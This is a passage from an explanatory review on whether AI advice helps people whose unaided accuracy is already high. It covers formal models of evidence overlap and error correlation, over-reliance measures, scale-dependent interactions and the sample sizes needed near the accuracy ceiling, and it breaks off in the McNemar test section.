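# Effects of AI Assistance When Unaided Human Accuracy Is Already High

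## What high baseline accuracy means and how AI assistance is compared

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to predict which patients will soon return to hospital, and judges use them in bail decisions. Researchers usually evaluate this arrangement with experiments that compare people's scores with and without the AI. The comparison works well enough when unaided people get a third of the answers wrong, but it is much harder to interpret when they get only one in twenty wrong.

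Take a person who is right 95 times in 100, and give that person an AI adviser. An experimenter picks 50 cases. On each one the person answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and decides again. The score comes out at 48 of 50 both times. Statisticians call this a null result, meaning that the study found no statistically significant difference. It could have come about in a number of ways:

- The adviser is no good, or the person ignores it.
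- The adviser is accurate but works from the same evidence as the person, so it has little to add. In the model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a weak AI that shares more than half of its evidence with the person even makes decisions worse.
- Nobody could have got the two failed cases right.
- The adviser rescued one wrong answer and spoiled one right answer.
- The adviser is good and the study is too small. Removing half of this person's errors would add, on average, about one right answer in 50.
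- The experimenter picked easy cases, and the adviser would have earned its keep on hard ones.

The score is 48 whether the adviser is useless, is useful but was tested in a study too small to detect the benefit, or corrects as many errors as it causes. A hospital thinking of buying the system would want to know which of these is true. It should drop a useless adviser, but a useful one whose benefit was missed should be tested in a larger study. An adviser that corrects as many errors as it causes might be worth keeping if someone can work out how to prevent the errors it causes. Readers therefore have to ask separately whether the person had room to improve, whether the study could have detected an improvement, and whether gains and losses cancelled out.

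### Baseline accuracy and headroom

Baseline accuracy is the share of decisions people get right on the task without AI, here 95%. Headroom is the difference between baseline accuracy and the highest score attainable on the task. The headroom here is five points only if the evidence is sufficient to decide every case correctly. Suppose that in 2 of every 100 scans the patient has a disease that leaves no trace on the image. Every competent reader, human or machine, will call those two scans clear and be wrong, so the highest attainable score is 98% and the headroom is three points.

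Both figures also depend on who decides what counts as a mistake. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Brady (2016) gives the commonly accepted definition of a radiologist's error of interpretation, a substantial departure from the consensus of peers, and considers even that loose. The choice of definition can change the baseline considerably. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 CT and MRI examinations that trainee radiologists read during overnight shifts. Senior doctors found 144 discrepancies (14.5% of examinations), but only 56 (5.6%) would have changed how doctors managed the patient. The trainees' baseline accuracy is therefore roughly 85% if every discrepancy counts as an error and 94% if only those 56 do, so the definition also affects how many errors an AI assistant could correct.

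### Two kinds of ceiling

A ceiling effect occurs when scores crowd near the top of the scale, so that real differences appear small or not at all. Coe (2025) describes pupils finding question after question easy, so their marks bunch at the top and the teacher learns little about who knows more. The same can happen with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a screening test for dementia with a maximum score of 30. Healthy adults can all score close to 30, however much their abilities differ. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* explains that the test would need a wider range of questions to tell them apart.

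The other ceiling comes from the task itself. For example, a pharmacist who checks ordinary prescriptions and gets 99 in 100 right would leave an assistant few errors to correct. A longer or finer scale would not reveal many more.

Harder questions solve the first problem but may not solve the second. If an experimenter fills a study with unusually tricky prescriptions, the pharmacist will make more errors and an assistant may visibly help. But the study then measures help with tricky prescriptions, which may amount to very little over a normal week at the counter. The two ceilings look the same in the scores, so distinguishing them requires knowing whether the cases in the study are as hard as the cases in the job.

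A ceiling can also limit improvement among a study's best participants even when average accuracy is well below the maximum. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied questions that people working alone answered correctly only 55.5% of the time, but they warn that their strongest participants had less room to improve than the others.

### People alone, AI alone, people with AI

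A full comparison needs scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which people with AI do better than people alone, from synergy, in which they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Many authors, including Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call synergy "complementarity" or "complementary performance".

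Some invented scores show how the two come apart.

| Invented study | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gain over people alone | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, strong AI | 70% | 90% | 84% | +14 | −6 |
| Experts, stronger AI | 95% | 98% | 97% | +2 | −1 |
| Experts, weaker AI | 95% | 88% | 96% | +1 | +1 |

The novices gain 14 points with AI assistance but still score lower than the AI alone, so they show augmentation without synergy. Synergy without augmentation is impossible, because synergy requires beating both the AI alone and people alone. In the bottom row, people are more accurate than the AI, so any improvement over their unaided score counts as both augmentation and synergy.

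Without the "AI alone" column, the experts with the stronger AI appear to have the better partnership, because they gain two points and the other experts gain one. Yet they score lower with their AI than it scores alone, while the other experts improve on theirs. Many experiments don't report a score for the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that AI agents keep up to date, includes 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, but only 171 came with that score. Researchers can use the rest to show augmentation but not to test for synergy.

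For some purposes, augmentation is the right thing to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pointed out that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, so the AI can't be used alone however well it scores. Sometimes there is no meaningful AI-alone result to compare, as when the outcome is how much a chess player has learned, a case that fits *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026).

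In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out what a team needs to reach synergy in yes-or-no decisions. If the final decision keeps the shared answer whenever the person and the AI agree, only disagreements matter, and synergy requires two conditions. When they disagree and the final decision follows the person, the AI must be wrong more than half the time. When it follows the AI, the person must be wrong more than half the time. High accuracy from both the person and the AI does not guarantee either condition. Bansal and colleagues point out that a team can fail if the person makes every mistake the AI makes and others besides, because that person will not catch the AI's errors.

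Riedl and Weidmann reserve "synergy" for gains that neither partner's own contribution can explain, which excludes gains from a person merely copying the AI's correct answers. The other works here use the word whenever the person and AI together score higher than either does alone.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Writing about automation in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. The distinction matters because a doctor may distrust a system and still accept its answer to save time.

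These behaviours are harder to count than to define. When the AI's advice and the person's final answer are both wrong, the person may have abandoned a correct answer to follow the AI, or may have made the same mistake unaided. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of counting. The "traditional" view counts both cases as over-reliance. The "appropriateness" view includes only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The "dominance" view gives a separate name to each of the eight combinations of right and wrong for first answer, AI advice and final decision, and uses "beneficial over-reliance" for what most people would call taking good advice.

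When a person's baseline accuracy is high, the measured rate of over-reliance can depend heavily on which count is used. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person who ignores it entirely is wrong in 5, 3 of which are among the AI's 10. The traditional count still gives an over-reliance rate of 30%, because the person was wrong in 3 of the 10 cases where the AI was wrong. The appropriateness count gives a rate of zero, which is plainly the better description. But experimenters can use that count only if they record a first answer before showing the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments.

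### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Accuracy also combines false positives and false negatives, which may have very different consequences. Here are invented counts for a radiologist who reads 1,000 scans, 50 of them from patients with the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist calls disease | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Radiologist calls clear | 10 | 910 | 920 |
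| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears, here 910 of 950, or about 96%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the reader gets right, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. Someone who called every scan clear without looking would also score 95%, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

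Overall accuracy can be high even when there is much room to improve on the errors that matter most. If an assistant helped this radiologist find five of the ten missed patients, sensitivity would rise from 80% to 90%, but accuracy would rise only from 95% to 95.5%. If the assistant also caused five new false alarms, accuracy would stay at 95%.

The same arithmetic explains why published baselines for one profession can look contradictory. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, radiologists err on about 4% of studies in typical practice, which includes both normal and abnormal images, but in one study they erred on 33% of images that all contained an abnormality. A set of only abnormal images measures only sensitivity. Many experimenters include extra diseased cases in their studies, which changes the unaided baseline.

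Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how suspicious a reader must be before calling disease. A radiologist with a lower threshold catches more patients but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* interprets as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every diseased case scores higher than every healthy one. For example, if a reader gives two diseased scans suspicion ratings of 5 and 3, and three healthy scans ratings of 4, 2 and 1, the diseased scan has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the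 AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

If an assistant only makes a radiologist more willing to diagnose disease, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, but the radiologist stays on the same ROC curve, so AUC doesn't change. A rise in AUC means the radiologist has become better at telling patients with the disease from those without it.

### Why high baselines matter

Professionals tend to be good at their jobs. Brady puts radiologists' day-to-day error rate at 3 to 5%, though many targeted studies find much higher rates. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 qualified examiners made 8,640 difficult comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. Their false-match rate was under 1%, and they missed 2.87% of true matches for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases.

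Mistakes in these jobs can also be terrible. A missed tumour may lead to a death, and a false match may put an innocent person in prison. Brady cites an estimate of one billion radiological examinations a year worldwide, so even a 4% error rate means about 40 million errors. An assistant that removed a tenth of them would prevent four million errors a year but raise accuracy only from 96% to 96.4%, a change too small for a study of 50 cases to detect.

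Most research on reliance has not examined people whose unaided accuracy is already high. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and many of the tasks were unrelated to what the participants knew.

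## Formal models of when assistance can help someone who is usually right

Whether AI advice raises a person's score depends on how many wrong answers it rescues and how many right ones it spoils. The correction rate, c, is the share of decisions the person would get wrong alone that they get right with the AI. The harm rate, h, is the share of decisions they would get right alone that they get wrong with it. If p is baseline accuracy, accuracy with the AI is p(1 − h) + (1 − p)c. Subtracting p gives

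change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × h

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any task with right and wrong answers. Accuracy rises only if c/h is greater than p/(1 − p), because an unaided person would get p/(1 − p) times as many answers right as wrong. The table shows how a hypothetical assistant with a correction rate of 40% and a harm rate of 2% would affect 1,000 decisions by three different people.

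| Baseline accuracy | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain | Break-even ratio c/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 of 250 | 15 of 750 | +85 | 3 |
| 95% | 20 of 50 | 19 of 950 | +1 | 19 |
| 99% | 4 of 10 | about 20 of 990 | about −16 | 99 |

Although the assistant's correction rate is 20 times its harm rate, it stops helping when the person's unaided accuracy reaches about 95.2%. For someone who is right 95% of the time, halving the harm rate to 1% would raise the net gain from 1 to 10.5 correct decisions per 1,000, while raising the correction rate from 40% to 50% would raise it only to 6. Designers of tools for people who are already accurate should therefore focus first on reducing harm.

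The two rates probably vary from person to person. An expert's few remaining mistakes may be on the hardest cases, where the AI fails too, which would lower the correction rate. But an expert may also be quicker to spot bad advice, which would lower the harm rate. Working out which effect is larger requires a model of what determines the rates, which the identity doesn't provide.

### Taking good advice and refusing bad advice

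Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, model a person who makes a yes-or-no decision, sees the AI's answer, and reconsiders only if it differs from their own. The final answer is right if both were right, if the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or if the person was wrong and accepted correct advice. For simplicity, they assume the AI is no more likely to err on cases the person gets wrong than on other cases.

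Under that assumption, to break even, the person must take good advice at least k times as often as bad advice, where k is the person's odds of being right divided by the AI's odds. A person who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. If the AI is also right 95% of the time, k is 1, so any ability to tell good advice from bad is enough. If the AI is right 75% of the time, its odds are 3 to 1 and k is 19/3, or about 6.3.

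Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people took correct opposing advice 34% of the time and wrong opposing advice 20% of the time, a ratio of 1.7. Someone who is right 95% of the time and responds to advice this way would need an AI that is right about 92% of the time to avoid becoming less accurate. People that accurate may handle advice differently, so the 92% figure is only illustrative.

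An AI can make it easier for people to decide when to follow it by showing how confident it is in each answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) derive a formula for the accuracy of a person who knows their own reliability and the AI's at each level of confidence, and who always follows whichever judgment is more likely to be right. They measure how informative the AI's confidence is with an AUC, here the probability that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

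Under the formula, a person who is 95% accurate on every case would reach about 95.7% with help from an AI that is also 95% accurate but has nearly uninformative confidence (an AUC of 0.6). With an AI that is only 85% accurate but has an AUC of 0.9, the same person would reach about 96.7%. The less accurate AI helps more because its confidence lets the person ignore it most of the times it is wrong. Both figures are best cases, since real people are unlikely to choose this well between their own answer and the AI's.

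### New information and the cost of misusing it

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a more general account of the same trade-off. Its central theorem is

benefit of assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is how much an ideal reasoner who knows what the person knows would gain from also seeing the AI's output. The behavioural penalty is the loss from the person falling short of that ideal. An ideal reasoner can always ignore useless advice, so the marginal value is never negative, and any harm must come from the penalty.

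An accurate AI adds little if it works from the same evidence as the person, but two sources with different evidence can together do what neither can alone. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI working from independent evidence each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. A flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, while flags from both mean an 83.1% chance.

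Suppose the doctor diagnoses the disease only when it is more likely than not. With either source alone, the doctor would clear everyone and be right 99.9% of the time, making 1,000 errors per million patients. With both sources, the doctor would make about 610 errors. An assistant can therefore be valuable even when baseline accuracy is very high, provided that its evidence is new.

The paper measures how new the AI's evidence is by its overlap, the share of that evidence the person already has. In its model, there is a pool of separate cues, and the person and the AI each hold some of them. If the AI has 10 cues and the person already knows 6 of them, the overlap is 0.6.

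In the worked-out version of the model, the task is to estimate a number, and each party's strength is its precision, which rises with the number of cues it has. The AI's marginal value falls as the person's own precision rises. For example, if the AI and the background knowledge each have a precision of 1 and the overlap is 0.5, perfect use of the AI would cut the expected squared error by 14% for a person with a precision of 1 and by 2.5% for a person with a precision of 9.

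The penalty in the model comes from correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a disease. A blood test then gives a result three times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, so the estimate should rise to 25%. An AI that has read the same test also points to the disease. If the doctor treats this as a second, independent sign of equal strength, the estimate rises to 50%, even though the AI has added no new evidence.

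Because of this double-counting, a weak AI makes decisions worse when more than half of its evidence is redundant. To help, the AI must exceed a minimum precision, which is higher for experts. At an overlap of 0.75, the minimum is 1 for the less expert person above and 5 for the more expert one.

### From squared error to right and wrong answers

Squared error doesn't translate directly into the share of decisions a person gets right. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the same six researchers rebuilt the model for questions with two equally likely answers.

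Each cue now favours one answer or the other, usually the right one. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly a person's cues together favour one answer over the other. Its average value, counted as positive when it favours the right answer, is the person's capability, τ. Someone working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a τ of about 0.91, and an accuracy of 95% to about 5.41, which is about six times as much evidence.

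With an AI, the person adds up the two totals, giving weight w_H to their own and w_A to the AI's, and picks the answer that the sum favours. Accuracy is then Φ(r), where

r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A τ_A λ))

Here τ_H and τ_A are the capabilities of the human and the AI, and λ is their overlap. The top line is the pull towards the right answer, and the bottom line is the noise. Overlap adds noise because a misleading cue they share misleads them both.

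For two equally able sources combined optimally, r is √(2/(1 + λ)) times its value for one source alone. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Overlap | Person and AI both 75% accurate | Person and AI both 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 97.1% |
| 0.9 | 75.6% | 95.4% |

At an overlap of 0.5, a person who is right 95% of the time gains 2.1 percentage points, and one who is right 75% of the time gains 3.2. These gains eliminate 42% of the first person's errors but only 13% of the second's. At an overlap of 0.9, the person who is right 95% of the time gains less than half a point, even with an equally good AI and perfect reasoning.

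If the 95% person ignores the overlap and gives both totals full weight, an AI that is 75% accurate, with an overlap of 0.9, lowers the person's accuracy to about 94.3%, or nearly seven extra mistakes per 1,000 decisions. Using the same AI perfectly would have raised it only to 95.02%.

Kong and colleagues divide the possible cases into three regions. In the impairment region the person does best alone, in the complementarity region the person does best with the AI (which is synergy), and in the automation region the AI does best alone. Their formulas give these boundaries for a 95% person who neglects overlap and gives the AI full weight:

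| Overlap | Impairment if AI accuracy is | Complementarity if it is | Automation if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | below 98.2% | above 98.2% |
| 0.75 | below 87.8% | 87.8% to 96.5% | above 96.5% |
| 0.9 | below 92.9% | 92.9% to 95.6% | above 95.6% |

At an overlap of 0.9, synergy requires the AI's accuracy to fall within a band less than three percentage points wide around the person's own. A hospital would struggle to measure either accuracy precisely enough to know whether the AI was within that band.

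But double-counting alone does limited damage in this model. Even with complete overlap and the worst choice of AI, a person who is 95% accurate and gives both sources full weight falls only to about 94%. That is a fifth more errors, which matters, but a fall of five or ten points in an experiment needs another explanation, such as people giving the AI far more weight than their own judgement.

Giving the AI less weight offers some protection against its errors. If the same person gives the 75% AI a little over a quarter of full weight, accuracy stays within about 0.01 points of 95%. But the person also gains less from a strong AI, so the AI alone begins to outperform the person using it at a lower level of AI accuracy. Advice to "trust the AI more" could raise accuracy in one deployment and lower it in another.

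### Why an expert's overlap may be high

Suppose a task has 100 cues and a person knows 80 of them. An AI that picks up 50 of the 100 at random will share about 40 with the person, so the overlap, the fraction of the AI's cues that the person already knows, is about 0.8. A better AI that picks up 90 at random will share about 72, and the overlap is still about 0.8. Kong and colleagues prove that, under random sampling from a common pool, the expected overlap equals the share of all cues that the person holds, no matter how many the AI picks up.

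A person who is accurate because they hold most of the available cues will therefore overlap heavily with any AI that draws on the same pool in this way, and will have little room to improve. If 80 of the 100 equally informative cues make a person 95% accurate, having all 100 would raise their accuracy to only 96.7%.

But a person can also be accurate because the task is easy and each cue is very informative. If 20 cues out of 100 are enough for 95% accuracy, using all 100 would give 99.99%, and the expected overlap is only 0.2. High baseline accuracy alone is not enough to determine which situation a person is in.

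The person and the AI also need not draw on the same pool of evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* allows for cues that the AI can't access, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside. How much the AI can help then depends on how much of its potential evidence the doctor already has. A doctor whose skill rests largely on bedside observation could be right 95% of the time and still learn a lot from an AI that reads old medical records.

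### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They answered alone, then saw a response from one of two AI models released in 2024, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, all where the AI recommended a definite answer.

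Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone, which puts them in the automation region. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, too close to the 78.7% that Llama scored alone to tell the two apart. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence 0.285 of the weight an ideal reasoner would give it (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). A second method gave an estimate of 0.254.

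The estimates of overlap are much less certain. One method gives 0.478 for GPT-4o and 0.365 for Llama. The other, which the researchers prefer, gives 0.071 and 0.127, so even which AI overlaps more with people depends on the method. Workers allowed for about a third of the overlap by one method and all of it by the other. By the preferred method, overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning.

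These results provide little evidence about people whose unaided accuracy is near the ceiling. The workers got almost four in ten answers wrong alone, and their overlap was low by the preferred estimate, so the data come from conditions where the model predicts that assistance will help. The 94.3% figure for the expert with the weak AI is a calculation that nobody has tested on such experts.

Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. The rule scored 2.6 points higher than the real workers who used GPT-4o but 1.4 points lower than those who used Llama. The real workers could read the AI's response and judge whether it made sense, which neither the rule nor the formal model behind it accounts for.

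### When both make the same mistakes

Overlap is hard to measure because nobody can list the cues a radiologist uses. Error correlation is easier to measure, since it requires only a record of which cases each party got wrong. The correlation is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the standard formula for the share of cases that both get wrong:

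e_H e_M + ρ √(e_H(1 − e_H) e_M(1 − e_M))

where e_H and e_M are the error rates of the human and the machine and ρ is the error correlation. If both are 95% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both fail on 0.25% of cases, and the AI is right on 95% of the person's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.5 it is right on 47.5% of them, and at 0.8 on only 19%. The correction rate can't exceed these figures if the person only ever chooses between the two answers.

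By the same formula, an error correlation that looks moderate can be the highest possible when one party is much weaker than the other. If a person who is right 95% of the time works with an AI that is right 75% of the time, the correlation between their errors can't exceed about 0.40. At that value, the AI is wrong on every case the person gets wrong, so it can't correct any of the person's errors.

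Guo and colleagues argue that when the correlation between two partners' errors is above a certain threshold, no method of combining their answers and confidence ratings can beat the more accurate partner. When both partners have the same accuracy, near 50%, the threshold is roughly equal to that accuracy. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of people and image-recognition models. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which was not significantly different from zero.

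The limit on how correlated two partners' errors can be is of little use for people who are usually right. Guo and colleagues state that nearly perfect partners need almost unrelated errors, but this doesn't follow from their formula. For two partners who are each 95% accurate, the full version of the formula gives a maximum correlation of about 18. No correlation can exceed 1, so it rules nothing out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the formula is exact only when accuracy is near chance.

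Even near chance, some improvement is possible above the threshold. In Kong and colleagues' model, two sources that are each 55% accurate, with an overlap of 0.9, have an error correlation of about 0.71. This is above the threshold, yet adding up their evidence raises accuracy to 55.1%. The theory and the image data do support the weaker claim that partners who share most of their mistakes can improve each other's accuracy only slightly.

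In an earlier model, the effect of correlation depends on how unequal the partners are. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) examines correlation between the partners' underlying confidence scores instead of their errors. In the model, more correlation lowers a pair's accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker partner's ability to the stronger one's. In the paper's image-classification data, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine and about 0.7 between two people, so a machine gave a more independent second opinion than another person did.

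### Not knowing how good the AI is

These models assume an ideal reasoner who knows how accurate the AI is, but real users often don't know this, especially after an update or on a new kind of case. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person making numerical forecasts can find a rule for using the AI that never does worse than ignoring it, at any level of AI accuracy within a plausible range.

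Such a rule exists if the AI has a known minimum relationship to the truth and its errors are unrelated or opposed to the person's. If the errors may be positively correlated, the rule requires a stronger AI or noisier forecasts from the person. This condition is harder for accurate people to meet because their forecasts contain little noise. Even with unrelated errors, a person whose forecasts are 5% noise (as a share of their variance) can count on only a hundredth of the improvement available to someone whose forecasts are 50% noise, if the AI is otherwise the same.

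Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of large language models and found that the two sets of errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. An accurate forecaster may still gain from such a model after learning its track record, but has less reason to expect a gain before then.

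### What the models leave out

The overlap models assume that people look just as carefully with an AI as without one. If someone who is right 95% of the time gathers a tenth less evidence because the AI is there, their own accuracy falls to about 94.1% before they read any advice. That is a bigger loss than double-counting caused in the example with the 75% AI. People might also look more carefully, since an assistant that handles routine cases could leave more time for hard ones. None of the models includes time saved as a benefit.

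These models also describe a single encounter. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* leaves for later work the possibility that people gradually learn how much an AI's evidence overlaps with their own, which would reduce the penalty. Berger and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that people who rely on advice may lose some of their skill, which would lower p. A study lasting one afternoon would not capture either process.

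The accuracy figures for the classification model assume that the two answers are equally likely, which is far from true in cancer screening. Kong and colleagues show that, for people who neglect overlap, making one answer more likely than the other never shrinks the regions where the person alone or the AI alone does best, and may enlarge them. Accuracy also counts a missed tumour and a false alarm equally, so a hospital could reasonably accept an assistant that slightly lowers overall accuracy if it leads to fewer missed tumours and more false alarms.

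## What statistics and simulations show about small samples near the ceiling

Formal models predict that an AI assistant will raise the accuracy of a person who is usually right by at most a few percentage points. That benefit is small on some scales of measurement but not on others, and an experiment's ability to detect it depends largely on how many decisions the experiment includes.

### Who benefits more depends on the scale

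A person's odds of being right are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Suppose an assistant doubles everyone's odds.

| Accuracy alone | Accuracy with doubled odds | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 44% |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 49% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 50% |

The person who starts at 50% gains nearly seven times as many percentage points as the person who starts at 95%, but eliminates a smaller share of their errors. Their odds of being correct rise by the same factor. An experimenter would conclude that accurate people benefit less if they reported only percentage points, but more if they reported only the share of errors removed.

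"Experts benefit less from AI than novices" is a claim about an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned that many interactions exist only on a particular scale. Loftus imagined a memory experiment in which the chance of recall fell faster in one condition than in another, and drew four curves that might relate the chance of recall to memory quality. Under two of the curves, memory quality also fell faster in that condition. Under another, it fell equally in both, and under the last, it fell more slowly in the condition where recall fell faster.

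The same thing can happen with AI assistance. Suppose an assistant raises novices' accuracy from 70% to 80% and experts' from 95% to 97.5%. The novices gain four times as many percentage points, but the experts' errors fall by half while the novices' fall by a third. The experts' odds of being correct also rise more, by a factor of 2.1 compared with 1.7 for the novices.

*Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, simulated 10,000 employees, some of whom joined a mentoring programme meant to stop people quitting. The programme cut the quitting rate from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. The on-site reduction was larger in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but smaller as a share of the original rate (30% against 76%). A company that wants to keep as many staff as possible should mentor the on-site workers, despite their smaller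 relative reduction.

Some interactions remain after any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. If AI raised novices from 70% to 80% and lowered experts from 95% to 93%, no such change could make the two effects equal. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call these interactions nonremovable. They found that only 4 of the 66 significant interactions in a year's issues of a psychology journal were nonremovable. When they gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, an example of an interaction that a change of scale could remove, only 4 recognized the problem.

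A study might instead find that novices improve and experts don't change. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this pattern "borderline nonremovable", because it depends on showing that the effect on experts is exactly zero. They warn that tests on people at the ceiling are "severely underpowered", so finding no effect there is poor evidence that none exists.

Which scale to use depends on the purpose of the study. *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) gives the example of texting parents whose children miss homework. If the aim is more A grades, pupils who would have got an A anyway really do benefit less, and the analysis should include the ceiling. If grades are only a stand-in for how involved pupils are, the ceiling hides part of the benefit. By the same reasoning, a hospital counting missed tumours should use percentage points or numbers of patients, while a psychologist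 asking whether experts use advice as well as novices do needs a scale with no upper limit.

### How many decisions a study needs

For two independent groups, the usual approximation for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

decisions per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

An arm is one of the groups being compared, and p₁ and p₂ are accuracy without and with AI. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The expression in square brackets measures the variability of right-or-wrong scores, which is greatest at 50% accuracy and falls to zero at 100%.

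| Accuracy alone | Decisions per arm to detect a halving of errors | Decisions per arm to detect a 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 118 | about 3,550 |
| 80% | 197 | about 2,625 |
| 95% | 903 | about 585 |
| 98% | 2,316 | impossible |

Detecting an assistant that halves errors takes a sample nearly eight times as large when unaided accuracy is 95% as when it is 70%. But detecting a gain of three percentage points takes a sample only about one-sixth as large at 95%, because scores vary less when almost everyone is right. Effects near the ceiling are hard to detect because the possible gains are so small, not because measurement is noisier. Someone who is right 98% of the time can't gain three points at all.

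The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect for a study of fixed size. With 200 decisions per arm and 95% baseline accuracy, this effect is about 4.5 percentage points, so the assistant would have to remove nine-tenths of all errors. With fewer than about 150 decisions per arm, the study would have less than 80% power even if the assistant were perfect.

Small studies of AI assistance are common, and some researchers report this problem themselves. *It makes you think* (2025) tested "provocations" meant to restore critical thinking among people who work with AI. With 12 people per condition, the study had a 47% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by convention. Its minimum detectable effect was 1.2 standard deviations, and all observed effects were below 0.5.

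Testing whether experts benefit less takes far more data than testing whether people benefit on average. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulated software teams that adopt AI. With about 48 teams, the simulated study had 89% power to detect an average change of 4 points in the share of software changes that fail. A test of whether the effect depended on a team's capability had only 61% power with 192 teams and needed 384 to reach 91%. These figures assume error-free measurement, so a real study would need more teams.

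A stricter significance threshold also increases the sample size needed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the threshold for novel causal claims at 0.005 instead of 0.05. At that threshold, detecting a rise in accuracy from 95% to 97.5%, which halves the errors, would take 1,531 decisions per arm instead of 903.

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. Suppose an assistant truly raises accuracy from 95% to 97.5%, and many teams each test it with 200 decisions per arm. Only about a quarter of them will get a significant result. That requires an observed gain of roughly 3.7 points or more, so every significant estimate will be too high. These estimates will average about 4.9 points, nearly twice the true gain. If journals publish only the significant studies, the assistant will appear to eliminate almost every error.

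### Paired data and the McNemar test

Experimenters can greatly reduce the number of decisions they need by comparing the same person's answers to the same cases with and without AI. Cases the person gets right both times, or wrong both times, don't show which condition is better. The McNemar test therefore uses only the cases the person gets right in one condition and wrong in the other, which are the errors the AI corrected and the right answers it turned into errors.

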